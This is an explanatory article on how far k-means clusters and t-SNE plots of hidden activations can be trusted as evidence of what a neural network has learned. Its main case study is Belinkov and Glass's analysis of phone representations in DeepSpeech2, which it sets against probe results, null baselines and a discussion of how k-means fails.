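# Reliability of k-means clustering and t-SNE plots as tools for inspecting learned neural representations

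## Hidden activations and what a group of them can show

K-means clustering and t-SNE are general methods for summarising data with too many measurements per item to inspect directly. K-means sorts the items into groups, and t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) plots them as dots in two dimensions. Researchers often use the two together to inspect what a neural network has learned, usually by making a scatter plot with coloured groups of dots. The groups depend on both the network and the settings the researcher picked, and it is hard to tell by eye which of the two a given group comes from.

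### Layers and activations

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and a hidden activation is the list of numbers that one of them produces for one input. One input might be a word or piece of a word in a language model, or a frame (a slice of sound about 20 milliseconds long) in a speech recogniser. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, every layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this stream as the channel through which the model's components exchange information, and researchers often collect activations from it.

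An activation with two numbers would be a point on a page, and one with three would be a point in a room. Real activations have far more numbers, but the same geometry applies. The distance between two activations is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers.

Hidden layers produce too many numbers to inspect without summaries. In *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Belinkov and Glass (2017) studied a recogniser whose hidden layers produce between 1,312 and 1,952 numbers per frame, and they collected more than 100,000 frames. One layer therefore fills a table with over 130 million entries. Plotting the coordinates two at a time is impractical, since a layer with 1,760 of them allows about 1.5 million plots. Inspecting them one at a time is not much better, because individual units often respond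 to several concepts with no evident connection, which Barez and colleagues call polysemanticity.

Researchers reduce the whole list of activations to two coordinates so that they can plot it. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, note that this reduction always distorts the data. They surveyed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and found that misreadings of the resulting plots were common. A typical mistake is to treat the distance between two groups in a plot as a measure of their similarity.

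### From activations to a coloured plot

To inspect a trained network, a researcher feeds it labelled inputs, such as frames of speech labelled with the sound being spoken, and saves the hidden activations of one layer. K-means divides these activations into a number of clusters (the cluster count, k) that the researcher chose in advance, and summarises each cluster by its centroid, the mean of its members. The researcher names each cluster after its most common label, called the majority label, and may discard clusters where that label's share is too small. The researcher then uses t-SNE to plot the centroids, or the activations themselves, in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay near, and colours the points by label. The researcher repeats the process for other layers and compares the plots. Belinkov and Glass followed all of these steps.

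Researchers were clustering hidden activations long before t-SNE. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) did so in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, and the best-known early example is Elman (1990), *Finding Structure in Time*. Elman trained a small recurrent network, which receives its own previous hidden activation along with each new input, to predict the next word in a stream of about 27,500 words. The stream consisted of 10,000 computer-generated sentences of two or three words, such as "woman smash plate", with a vocabulary of 29 words. Each word was represented by a vector with a single 1 in its own position. All pairs of words were therefore equally far apart, and the vectors did not encode any similarity between "woman" and "man".

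After training, Elman froze the weights, ran the text through once more and saved the 150-number hidden activation at every word. He averaged the activations for each word and clustered the 29 averages into a tree in which similar words join first. Verbs fell on one large branch and nouns on another. The verbs divided according to whether they take a direct object. The nouns divided into animate and inanimate, and the animate nouns divided further into humans and animals.

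It is tempting to sum this up by saying that the network learned grammatical categories. That sentence, and the similar sentences people write under t-SNE plots, run together five separate claims:

1. Decodability: a classifier can recover the label from the activation.
2. Nearness: points of one class lie nearer to each other than to points of other classes.
3. Gaps: empty or nearly empty space separates the classes.
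4. Learning: training produced this arrangement.
5. Use: the model relies on the arrangement when it computes its output.

### Decodable, near, separated

To test whether a label can be decoded from hidden activations, researchers typically train a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from those activations, while keeping the network fixed. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes a weighted sum of the activation values and compares it with a threshold.

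A linear probe can recover a label from activations even when points with the same label are far apart. Suppose class A has activations at (0, 0) and (0, 100), and class B has activations at (1, 0) and (1, 100). A linear probe can classify all four correctly using only the first number. But each point is at distance 1 from a point in the other class and 100 from the other point in its own class. Because the second number dominates these distances, k-means with k = 2 groups the points by that number and returns two clusters, each half A and half B.

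A plot of speech activations could well group points by speaker rather than by the label being studied. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) uses speaker identity and phonetics as its example of two kinds of information in one set of activations, and points out that a high decoding score shows that information is available but doesn't measure how much it shapes the representation. Because a layer can contain information that has little effect on the plot, a plot in which the colours for different labels mix freely is no evidence that the label is missing from the layer.

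Points of the same class can also be closer together on average than points of different classes without any gap between the classes. For example, suppose 1,000 points lie on a line at 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1, with the lower half labelled A and the upper half B. Two points of the same class are on average 0.17 apart, and two points of different classes 0.5. A single threshold decodes the label perfectly, but neighbouring points are 0.001 apart everywhere, including at the boundary between A and B. K-means with k = 2 will split the line exactly in the middle and return two clusters, each containing only one class. As *Clustering strategy and method selection* (2015) observes, the method assigns each point to the closest centroid, whether or not gaps separate the resulting clusters.

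*A Critical Note on the Evaluation of Clustering Algorithms* (Zhang, Zhong and Yuan, 2019) gives an example from real data, the heights and weights of 400 men and women. The two sexes overlap so much that the plotted points look like one cloud. K-means with k = 2 still split the cloud, and the halves agreed moderately with the sex labels, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.569 (chance agreement scores about 0 and perfect agreement scores 1).

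### Classes and clusters

These examples depend on the difference between a class and a cluster, which the coloured plot tends to obscure. A class is a set of points that share a label, and the label comes from outside the activations, as when a phonetician marks a frame as an "s" or a grammar book lists a word as a noun. A cluster is a set of points that a procedure has grouped by the distances between them, so it need not match any class.

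A single class can form several well-separated clusters. Zhang and colleagues built a data set with one class in a single dense cloud and the other in two clearly separated clouds. K-means with k = 3 found the three clouds, but its adjusted Rand index against the labels was only 0.499. With k = 2 it merged the two clouds of the same class and scored a perfect 1. Choosing k by agreement with the labels would therefore have given the worse description of the points. It is at least as common for several classes to form a single cluster. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) describes a projection of data with six labels in which three classes overlap and two others overlap, leaving perhaps three clusters.

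Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that no definition of the true clusters exists, because people cluster for different purposes and need different things from the result. If so, there is no such definition against which to judge either the labels or the algorithm. A biologist sorting animals into species must accept clusters that vary widely in size and spread, but k-means penalises such variation. Hennig also warns against assuming that a real category will form a cluster. Men and women are meaningful categories, but their answers to an attitude survey may not differ noticeably, let alone form two separate groups.

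Researchers can interpret a match or mismatch between phones and clusters of hidden activations only after specifying whether they are testing how near the points are to each other or whether gaps separate groups of points. A mismatch alone does not show that the network or k-means has failed.

### Artefacts and null baselines

Even if the classes form separate groups in the activations, training may not have separated them, because the inputs may already have been grouped. For example, if the inputs fall into two groups at 0 and 10, an untrained layer that multiplies everything by 0.7 produces activations at 0 and 7, which are still separate.

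Tony Plate raised an objection of this sort to Elman's tree before it was published. Elman credits him in a footnote with the warning that averaging could introduce a statistical artefact, a pattern that comes from the method or its settings and not from the activations. Plate argued that the hidden activation at a word mixes that word with what came before it. In Elman's text, "man" and "woman" follow the same kinds of words, while "smash" follows a different kind. Averaging over hundreds of occurrences makes the part of the activation that reflects the preceding words nearly the same for "man" and "woman" and different for "smash". The two nouns would then sit close together even if the weights were random.

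Elman replied by clustering all of the roughly 27,500 activations individually, without averaging. Every occurrence landed on the branch of its own word, and the upper part of the tree stayed the same, so averaging had not created the groupings. The result is weaker evidence that the groupings came from learning, because an untrained recurrent network also mixes the preceding words into each activation and might well produce some of the same branches. Clustering the same network's activations before training would test the claim about learning directly.

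Such a comparison is a null baseline, the result of running the same analysis after removing the structure in question from the data. What to remove depends on the claim.

Decodability concerns the link between activations and labels, but a probe can fit labels even when there is no such link. A linear probe on 1,760 numbers can fit any labelling of 1,761 points, even a random one, unless the points happen to be unluckily aligned. Testing on fresh data catches most of this, but not all. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, which randomise the labels so that a probe can succeed only by memorising, for instance by storing an arbitrary label for each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Linear probes tended to have high selectivity and more complex probes low selectivity, so a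 complex probe's good score may reflect its ability to memorise rather than information in the activations.

A test for gaps between clusters compares the data with a baseline that has no gaps. *Inference for Clustering* (2026) traces tests of this kind to SigClust, a 2008 method that compares the data with a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. A test of what a network has learned uses an untrained network as the baseline, and this baseline is often high. Belinkov reports several studies in which probes decoded a significant amount of information from networks with random weights.

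In *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Chater and Conkey (1992) compared Elman's experiment with a clustering that used no network. They first trained their own version of the network, whose tree separated nouns from verbs rather poorly. Then they computed directly from the text how likely each word was to follow each other word, clustered those probabilities, and got a tree very similar to their network's. This doesn't make the groups an artefact, because the network had to learn the statistics of the text during training, and the tree is decent evidence that it did. But saying that the network's activations reflect which words tend to come next is more modest than saying that the network discovered nouns and verbs, and the tree supports the modest claim just as well.

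### Present and unused

A model may not use a label even if the label can be decoded from its activations, the label's classes are far apart, and training produced that arrangement. Barez and colleagues mention, for example, information left over from earlier processing that remains in an activation though no later computation uses it.

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample small enough to check by hand. The label is 0 or 1, and the final hidden activation equals the label. The model computes scores for two possible answers. The first always scores 0, and the second scores the label minus 2, which is −2 or −1. A plot of the activations would show two clean, correctly coloured groups, even though the model outputs the first answer for both.

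Whether the model uses the grouping here depends on which output the researcher measures, and no picture of the activations can settle which one to measure. The label never changes the model's top-scoring answer, but it does change the probabilities. If the model sampled its answers as language models usually do, with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of the scores, it would give the second answer about 12% of the time for label 0 and 27% for label 1.

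## A speech-recognition study that used the whole procedure

Belinkov and Glass tested whether a speech recogniser trained only to write letters also learns to represent phones, the distinct sounds of speech. English spelling gives some reason to expect this. To write "bought", a network must produce a silent "g", so it might help to work out the sounds first and then the letters. Belinkov and Glass mainly used probes, but they also examined the same layers with k-means clusters and t-SNE plots. Readers can therefore check the plots against probe results for the same network.

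### The recogniser

The recogniser is DeepSpeech2, designed by the Chinese company Baidu. Belinkov and Glass used a public reimplementation already trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of about 1,000 hours of people reading English aloud. This version has a word error rate of 12% on LibriSpeech's clean test recordings.

The input is a spectrogram, which gives the strength of the sound at 161 frequencies in each frame. A new frame starts every 10 milliseconds. Two convolutional layers, cnn1 and cnn2, slide small filters across time and frequency. Seven recurrent layers, rnn1 to rnn7, then carry information along the recording in both directions, so the activation for one frame can depend on sounds before and after it. A final layer turns each frame's 1,760 numbers into scores for 29 symbols: the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a "blank" that stands for no letter.

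The training data pair each recording with its text but don't indicate which frame belongs to which letter. The training method, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), raises the total probability of all assignments of symbols to frames that give the right text after merging repeats and then deleting blanks. With a dash for the blank, "cc-aat" and "c-a-tt" both reduce to "cat". Training uses no phone labels, so if activations for the same phone lie close together in a hidden layer, that must come from the sound itself or from learning to output letters.

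### Frames and phone labels

The phone labels came from TIMIT, a set of recordings in which people marked by hand where each phone begins and ends. Belinkov and Glass used 60 labels, leaving out the one for silence at the start and end of an utterance. The labels are fine-grained (the brief closure before a "t" has its own label), and their frequencies vary widely. In the training portion, "s" covers 69,903 of 988,012 frames, and the rarest label covers 198.

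For their main probe, Belinkov and Glass trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 500 units on each DeepSpeech2 layer and scored it on separate test recordings. Always guessing "s" would be right for 7.25% of frames.

Belinkov and Glass used TIMIT's development set for the clusters, which has 400 utterances and 107,620 frames, or about 18 minutes of speech. DeepSpeech2's convolutional layers normally move two frames at a time (a stride of 2), so each one halves the number of frames, and only 25,469 would have remained after cnn2. To avoid this loss, the researchers ran the convolutions without strides.

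*On Internal Language Representations in Deep Learning* (Belinkov, 2018), a doctoral thesis that covers the same experiments in more detail, notes that the network was trained with strides. Once the strides were removed, it predicted a blank at more than 50% of frames instead of 5%. The plots therefore show a network running somewhat differently from the one that achieved the 12% error rate.

### From 100,000 frames to 500 points

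Belinkov and Glass ran k-means separately on each layer with k = 500, so clusters averaged about 215 frames. They plotted the 500 centroids with t-SNE, using a colour and a shape for each majority label. Because the plots omit individual frames, they don't show the spread within each cluster.

Some clusters were noisy, so they made a second set of plots that keeps a cluster only if its majority label covers at least 10–20% of its members. The exact threshold depended on how much data would remain, and neither the paper nor the thesis gives the value for each layer. These thresholds are low, since at 10%, nine in ten frames of a cluster may have a different label from the one on the plot, and "s" alone makes up about 7% of all frames.

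The procedure came from *Learning word-like units from joint audio-visual analysis* (Harwath and Glass, 2017). Harwath and Glass had trained a network to match photographs with spoken descriptions of them. They extracted about 1.16 million segments from the descriptions, each between half a second and a second long, and the network turned each segment into a vector of 1,024 numbers. They clustered the vectors using k-means with k = 500, named each cluster by majority vote among the words in its segments, and plotted the centroids with t-SNE. The clusters named "lake", "river", "pond" and "waterfall" were close together in the plot.

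Belinkov and Glass borrowed this procedure from Harwath and Glass but changed several parts of it. Harwath and Glass plotted only the 150 clusters with the lowest variance, meaning the smallest average squared distance between members and centroid. Computing variance requires no labels, whereas the 10–20% rule selects clusters using the same labels that colour the plot. Harwath and Glass also tried six values of k from 250 to 2,000, each with a loose and a strict variance limit. At k = 500, switching from the loose limit to the strict one raised purity, the share of segments that match their cluster's label, from 0.396 to 0.591. It also cut the number of clusters from 499 to 278 and the number of segments from about 1.10 million to 0.62 million.

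The networks were also trained differently. Harwath and Glass's network scored a match by the inner product of two vectors, so training directly shaped the geometry that k-means later used. DeepSpeech2 was trained with CTC, which rewards correct text but does not require activations for the same phone to be close together, so there was less reason to expect distinct clusters.

### The plots beside the probe accuracies

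The table lists the probe accuracy at each layer beside what Belinkov and Glass reported seeing in the unpruned plots. They described the layers between the input and rnn4 collectively as lower layers without a clear structure.

| Layer | Probe accuracy, with strides (%) | Groups of same-phone centroids |
| --- | --- | --- |
| input | 36.64 | fairly clean |
| cnn1 | 45.99 | no labelled plot |
| cnn2 | 16.86 | no clear structure |
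| rnn1 | 23.19 | no clear structure |
| rnn2 | 27.22 | no clear structure |
| rnn3 | 29.39 | no clear structure |
| rnn4 | 32.08 | some groups |
| rnn5 | 33.67 | some groups, such as one for "z" |
| rnn6 | 26.96 | less structure |
| rnn7 | 21.57 | less structure |

The accuracies in the table come from Belinkov's thesis and are for the network with its usual strides, while the plots are for the network without them. Accuracies for the version without strides appear only in a chart. They follow the same general pattern, with a large drop at cnn2, a steady climb through the recurrent layers and a fall at the end, but they vary less across the recurrent layers. The table's ranking of the layers is therefore probably a fair guide to the network without strides, but the exact gaps between layers are not.

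After pruning, groups were easier to see at every layer, and especially at rnn5.

Belinkov and Glass call the plots "mostly in line" with the probe results. The agreement is better than that for the nine layers with a labelled plot. They saw groups at the input, rnn4 and rnn5, which had the three highest probe accuracies of the nine. But they judged the plots by eye and computed no score for how well the phones separate. Knowing the accuracies beforehand would also make agreement more likely, and they don't mention any precaution against this.

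The cleanest groups of all are in the spectrogram, before the network has computed anything. Whatever made the "fairly clean" plot, it wasn't training.

### Where the two disagree

Phones are easier to decode from cnn1 than from any other layer, with accuracy more than nine percentage points higher than at the input. The probe's hidden layer does not explain this gain, because a linear probe also improves, from 31.57% at the input to 39.72% at cnn1. If the plots followed the probes, cnn1 would have the clearest groups in the study.

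Belinkov and Glass write instead that groups become harder to detect after the input layer. The labelled plots in the thesis skip from the input to cnn2, so a reader can't check whether this holds at cnn1. By the probe's measure, the first convolution makes phones easier to recover and the second causes the loss, but someone who had only the plots and their description would probably conclude that the network starts losing phone information at once. cnn1 may have both messier clusters and better decodability than the input, since a probe can ignore dimensions that dominate the distances, but the published results include no plot or clustering score for that layer to confirm this.

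The plots and the probe also disagree in smaller ways. At cnn2, where the plot has no clear structure, the probe is right more than twice as often as the "s" baseline. Accuracy rises by 4.0 points from rnn1 to rnn2 without any reported change in the plots, but by only 2.7 points from rnn3 to rnn4, where groups reappear. A verbal description with three or four grades is too coarse to show changes of this size. The accuracies also come from the version with strides.

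A plot of a whole layer can also hide large changes in a few phones. Using a reduced set of 48 phones, Belinkov found that the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) rose between the input and rnn5 from 7.2% to 42.5% for the sound at the start of "church", and from 8.3% to 34.9% for the sound at the start of "judge". These two phones make up about 1.3% of the training frames, so few of the 500 centroids are likely to have their labels. For the same reason, their improvement has little effect on overall accuracy, which is lower at rnn5 than at the input.

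Belinkov and Glass suggest that results are poor at rnn6 and rnn7 because the top layers concentrate on longer-range information needed for spelling. A peer reviewer raised another possibility: CTC networks can produce their outputs late, so a top-layer activation may describe a sound from a few frames earlier. The published paper includes a test of this with probes that take a window of neighbouring frames as input. Accuracy rose by 10–15 points, and the drop at the top became somewhat milder but did not go away. There is no matching test for the clusters, though a delay would affect them too. A cluster could be quite pure for the previous phone but look noisy because its labels are a few frames off.

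### Other measurements of the same kind

Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017), in *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, measured nearness without clusters or t-SNE. They also studied a network that matches speech with images, but theirs was trained on synthetic speech. For triples of syllables such as "be", "me" and "my", they checked whether the vector for "my" was closer to "me", which shares its consonant, than to "be". Accuracy over 34,288 triples was 72% for the input features, 84% at the second recurrent layer and 75% at the fifth, compared with 50% for guessing. Their probes also did best at the first two recurrent layers. The accuracy scores quantify a comparison that Belinkov and Glass made by eye.

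The DeepSpeech2 probe results have been replicated on other data sets, so the gain at cnn1 was not specific to TIMIT. In *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, Belinkov, Ali and Glass (2019) repeated the probes on two English data sets and one Arabic one, using a lighter version of DeepSpeech2 with five recurrent layers. In all three, accuracy rose at the first convolution, dropped sharply at the second, climbed through the recurrent layers and fell at the last one.

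Belinkov and colleagues also trained probes to predict letters. From the second-to-last layer to the last, accuracy on LibriSpeech fell by a relative 5.49% for phones and 4.35% for letters, and on the Arabic data by 12.94% and 10.60%. The smaller loss for letters fits the idea that the top layer leans towards spelling, but they acknowledge that this can't explain the whole drop. The 2019 study used neither clustering nor t-SNE, so the 2017 plots remain unreplicated.

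Speech researchers still use both tools. *SpidR* (2025), which presents a speech model trained without transcripts, includes a t-SNE plot of about 15,000 phone vectors from the model's sixth layer. Each point is an individual phone rather than a centroid, and its vector is averaged over the phone's duration. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Transformer Layers in Wav2Vec 2.0, XLS-R, and Whisper* (2025) applies k-means and t-SNE layer by layer to see how well three speech models separate speakers. It adds the scores that the 2017 study lacked, including the adjusted Rand index and the silhouette score, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the nearest other one.

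### Settings the study did not vary

The 2017 plots depend on at least five choices whose effect Belinkov and Glass did not test:

- **Cluster count.** They used k = 500 at every layer, the value from Harwath and Glass, and report no other.
- **Pruning threshold.** It lay somewhere between 10% and 20%, and they do not compare results at different values.
- **Perplexity.** This t-SNE setting fixes roughly how many neighbours each point attends to. The paper doesn't give its value.
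- **Random seed.** K-means and t-SNE usually start from random positions and can end in different results. The paper mentions no repeated runs.
- **Sample size.** All the plots use the full development set, with no smaller or larger sample for comparison.

They tested the probe results much more thoroughly, on two versions of DeepSpeech2, with and without strides, and with three sets of labels and several window widths. The thesis also compares three kinds of probe. None of the paper's three peer reviewers asked for similar checks on the plots. The one who commented on the centroid figure found it too small and dense, and suggested a single legend.

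## What k-means does to activations

Belinkov and Glass ran k-means with k = 500 at every layer and got 500 clusters each time, but k-means would also have produced 500 clusters from random numbers. How closely such clusters match real groups depends on the algorithm and on the geometry of the activations.

### The objective and the two steps

K-means places k centroids so that the activations lie as close to them as possible. For activations x₁, …, xₙ and centroids c₁, …, cₖ, the objective is

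E = Σᵢ minⱼ ‖xᵢ − cⱼ‖²

In words, take each activation's squared distance to its nearest centroid and add these up. Finding the centroids with the smallest E is NP-hard, so researchers use an approximation called Lloyd's algorithm. It starts from k initial centroids, often randomly chosen activations, and repeats two steps until nothing changes:

1. Assign each activation to its nearest centroid.
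2. Move each centroid to the mean of the activations assigned to it.

Neither step can increase E, so the algorithm eventually stops. But it may stop at a local optimum, a grouping that neither step can improve even though a better one exists.

The borders between k-means clusters are always flat. A point x lies on the border between centroids a and b when ‖x − a‖² = ‖x − b‖². Expanding both sides cancels ‖x‖² and leaves 2x·(b − a) = ‖b‖² − ‖a‖², which is a linear equation in x. Its solutions form a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in 1,760. K-means therefore divides the whole space into k cells with flat sides, so it assigns every point to a cluster and cannot return a ring-shaped one.

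### Groups that k-means invents or cuts up

Adding centroids lowers the k-means objective even when the data has no groups. For points spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, the mean squared distance to the nearest centroid is 0.167 with one centroid. It falls to 0.104 with two centroids, which split the square in half, and to 0.042 with four, which split it into quarters. Raykov, Boukouvalas and colleagues (2016) point out in *What to Do When K-Means Clustering Fails* that the objective reaches zero once every point has its own centroid.

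K-means makes a different error on long clusters. Suppose the points form two thin parallel strips, each 10 long, with a gap of 2 between them. If each strip gets its own centroid, the mean squared distance from points to their centroids is 8.3. If both strips are cut across the middle, so that each cluster contains half of each strip, it falls to 3.1. Cutting across gives the lower mean squared distance whenever the strips are more than twice as long as the gap between them.

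Raykov and colleagues found the same problem in a test with three elongated groups that hardly overlapped, one of them rotated. K-means scored 0.56 on normalised mutual information (NMI), which runs from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones. Restarting it 100 times didn't help. Even when they started it from the true groups, it moved away from them because they had a worse value of E.

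K-means can also split a large group and fail to separate a small one beside it. For 1,000 points spread evenly between 0 and 10 on a line and another 20 at position 14, separating the two groups gives E ≈ 8,300. Cutting the large group in half and adding the small one to the right-hand half lowers E to about 2,900. In a test by Raykov and colleagues with groups holding 69%, 29% and 2% of the points, k-means split the largest group and scored 0.48. In another test, k-means used one of its three centroids for two stray points and merged two real groups.

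K-means can recover elongated clusters of very different sizes when the gaps between them are wide enough. It scored a perfect 1.00 on three such groups. Speech frames are probably harder to cluster, because "s" has about 350 times as many frames as the rarest phone in TIMIT's training portion.

A large k makes some of these errors less harmful, because many small cells can cover a long or large group without mixing it with its neighbours. But each cluster then contains only part of a group. Belinkov and Glass used 500 clusters for 60 phone labels, so each common phone would probably have been split across several clusters even if the phones had been perfectly separated.

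### Getting stuck in many dimensions

Lloyd's algorithm can fail even on round groups of equal size. Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *The Catastrophic Failure of The k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*, traced this to each point's influence on its own centroid. If two clusters of 20 points each are correct except for one misplaced point, that point is one of the 20 averaged to get the wrong centroid, so it pulls that centroid towards itself.

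In Lederman and colleagues' model, the true centres vary with variance 1 in each coordinate, and the points scatter around them with variance σ². The misplaced point's expected squared distance, per coordinate, is 1.8 + 0.95σ² to the wrong centroid and 1.05σ² to the right one. Once σ² exceeds about 18, the wrong centroid is nearer and the point stays in the wrong cluster. With enough dimensions, chance variation around these averages hardly matters. Lederman and colleagues proved that k-means then leaves nearly every division of the points unchanged, so it returns the division it started with.

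The groups may still be recoverable when Lloyd's algorithm gets stuck. Hartigan's algorithm, an older variant that moves one point at a time and corrects for each point's influence on its own cluster's mean, doesn't get stuck in the same way. On 200 newsgroup documents, each represented by 5,000 numbers, the best of 500 runs scored an NMI of 0.54 with Hartigan's algorithm and 0.27 with Lloyd's.

This problem is less of a concern for the 2017 speech study, whose clusters averaged 215 frames. For two clusters of that size, the same calculation gives a σ² threshold above 200. The problem is a greater concern for a study that clusters a few hundred prompts, each represented by several thousand numbers.

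### Offsets, lengths and very large values

Activations in language models often share a large offset from the origin. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that average activations for different tokens in GPT-2's last layer centre on a point 379 units from the origin. They typically lie about 0.3 times that distance from the centre.

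Centring, which subtracts the mean activation from every activation, doesn't change the clusters that ordinary k-means finds, because moving every point by the same amount leaves the distances between them unchanged. It does change cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Before centring, activations that are far from the origin relative to their spread all point in nearly the same direction, so their cosine similarities are all high.

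Researchers often scale activations to unit length before clustering them, so that only direction counts. Suppose two activations, (110, 0) and (90, 0), have a shared offset of (100, 0). Scaling them directly turns both into (1, 0), though they were 20 apart. Centring them first, by subtracting the shared offset, gives (10, 0) and (−10, 0), which still point in opposite directions after scaling. It is therefore usually better to centre activations before scaling them to unit length.

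After centring, an average cosine near zero between k-means centroids is weak evidence about how they are arranged. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) found that centring reduced this average from 0.362 to 0.002 in the language model Pythia-160m, which the paper describes as consistent with centroids spread evenly in all directions. But *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if K vectors have equal lengths after their own mean is subtracted, their average cosine is exactly −1/(K − 1), however they are arranged. For 500 centroids, that is −0.002.

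The effect of centring and scaling varies. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026), they changed the score of a nearest-neighbour classifier by less than 0.005. The lengths of the activations varied by only about 10% within each model, so scaling had little variation to remove. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) compared a model's activations for demographic groups with survey data. Centring raised the overall correlation from 0.185 to 0.301 but lowered it within each of the three types of group tested.

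When activations vary widely in length, ordinary k-means may group them by length. The points (1, 0) and (10, 0) have the same direction but are 9 apart, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are only 1.4 apart. Lee and Vijayan (2024), in *Searching for Internal Symbols Underlying Deep Learning*, found so many weak activations in image classifiers that clustering made the zero vector the most prominent centre, and they removed those activations before continuing. Scaling all activations to unit length instead would have enlarged tiny, possibly random differences between the weak ones until they counted as much as any others.

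A few dimensions with very large values are a more serious problem. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes these "massive activations" as pervasive. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest values reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30–40 in Llama-3-8B. If two activations differ by 8,000 in one coordinate and by 1 in each of 1,500 others, the first coordinate adds 64 million to their squared distance, while the others add 1,500 in total. K-means will probably give activations with such large values their own centroid before it separates anything else.

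A cluster of tokens with massive activations may have little to do with meaning. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that once a token develops a massive activation, its vector points in nearly the same direction regardless of the input.

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) measured how much a few dimensions dominate similarity in four earlier language models. When they removed one of the 768 dimensions in layer 11 of BERT and recomputed the cosines between random pairs of tokens, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variance in the original ones. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance, which k-means uses. The dominant dimensions were generally not the ones that most influenced the model's output.

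Scaling to unit length doesn't help here, since a vector like (8000, 1, 1) still consists almost entirely of its first coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising, which means subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They found that cosine similarities then matched human judgements of word similarity more closely. However, standardising gives a dimension containing only faint noise as much weight as any other.

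### Centroids that no input produces

A centroid is the average of the activations in a cluster, and Rumbelow (2026) notes in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* that the model may never produce that average as an activation. Suppose a layer only outputs (1, 0) for one kind of input and (0, 1) for another. If k-means puts equal numbers of both in a cluster, the centroid is (0.5, 0.5), which the layer never outputs.

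The 2017 plots show only centroids, so some of their 500 dots may represent vectors far from any real frame. A researcher can check this by measuring the distance from each centroid to the nearest member of its cluster, or avoid the problem by plotting that member instead.

### Silhouette score and adjusted Rand index

To compute the silhouette score of one point, let a be its mean distance to the other members of its cluster. Let b be its mean distance to the members of another cluster, using whichever other cluster makes this smallest. The score is

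s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Averaging s over all points gives a score for the whole clustering.

Clusters can have a high silhouette score without a gap between them. Points spread evenly along a line and cut in half by k-means score about 0.63. In high dimensions, well-separated groups can also score close to zero. For example, two round groups in 1,000 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and centres 10 apart, score about 0.02. A flat border halfway between them would misclassify almost no points, but the small random differences in each dimension add up, so two points in the same group are typically 44.7 apart and two in different groups 45.8 apart. Researchers should therefore compare a silhouette score with a null baseline that has the same number of dimensions, rather than with a fixed cutoff.

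The adjusted Rand index (ARI) compares two groupings of the same points, such as the results of two k-means runs. It counts the pairs of points that are together in both groupings and corrects for chance:

ARI = (T − C) / (M − C)

Here T is the number of pairs of points that both groupings put together, and M is the average number of pairs that each grouping puts together. C is the value of T expected by chance, which is the product of the two groupings' pair counts divided by the total number of possible pairs. Suppose one run divides six points into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and another divides them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Of the 15 possible pairs, the first run puts 6 together, the second puts 7 together, and 4 are together in both. So T = 4, M = 6.5 and C = 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8, which gives an ARI of 0.32. The score is low even though the runs disagree about only one point, because there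 are so few points.

### Why stable clusters may not be real groups

Researchers often repeat a clustering and treat agreement between runs as a sign that the groups are real. The meaning of that agreement depends on what they changed from one run to the next.

Changing only the k-means seed changes the starting centroids but not the activations. Bubeck, Meila and von Luxburg (2009), in *How the initialization affects the stability of the k-means algorithm*, studied well-separated groups that each contain at least one starting centroid. The centroids tend to stay in the groups where they started, so the result depends on how many start in each. With two groups and k = 3, k-means splits one group in about half the runs and the other in the rest.

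Running the same network on a different data sample tests whether the clusters depend on the particular words or recordings the researcher chose.

Researchers can also test whether clusters persist when the network is retrained from different random weights. The two networks' coordinates don't correspond, so researchers can't compare centroids directly. Instead, they can give both networks the same inputs and compute the adjusted Rand index (ARI) between the groupings. Clusters that are stable across k-means seeds and data samples can still differ between training runs. A 2023 image study found low agreement between such runs.

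None of these tests shows that gaps separate the clusters. On the evenly filled line with k = 2, each round of k-means halves the distance between the cut and the middle, so every seed leads to almost the same cut. A new sample from the same line barely moves it. The ARI between runs will be close to 1 even though the line has no groups.

K-means can also put real groups into stable but wrong clusters. If three tight groups of equal size lie at 0, 1 and 10, the best solution with k = 2 always merges the first two. *Clustering Stability* (von Luxburg, 2010) explains the general result, which von Luxburg and Ben-David proved with colleagues. The result assumes that k-means always finds the best solution. If that solution is unique, the clusters become perfectly stable as the sample grows, whether or not k is right. The clusters stay unstable if several solutions tie, as in an evenly filled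 square, where a horizontal and a vertical cut are equally good.

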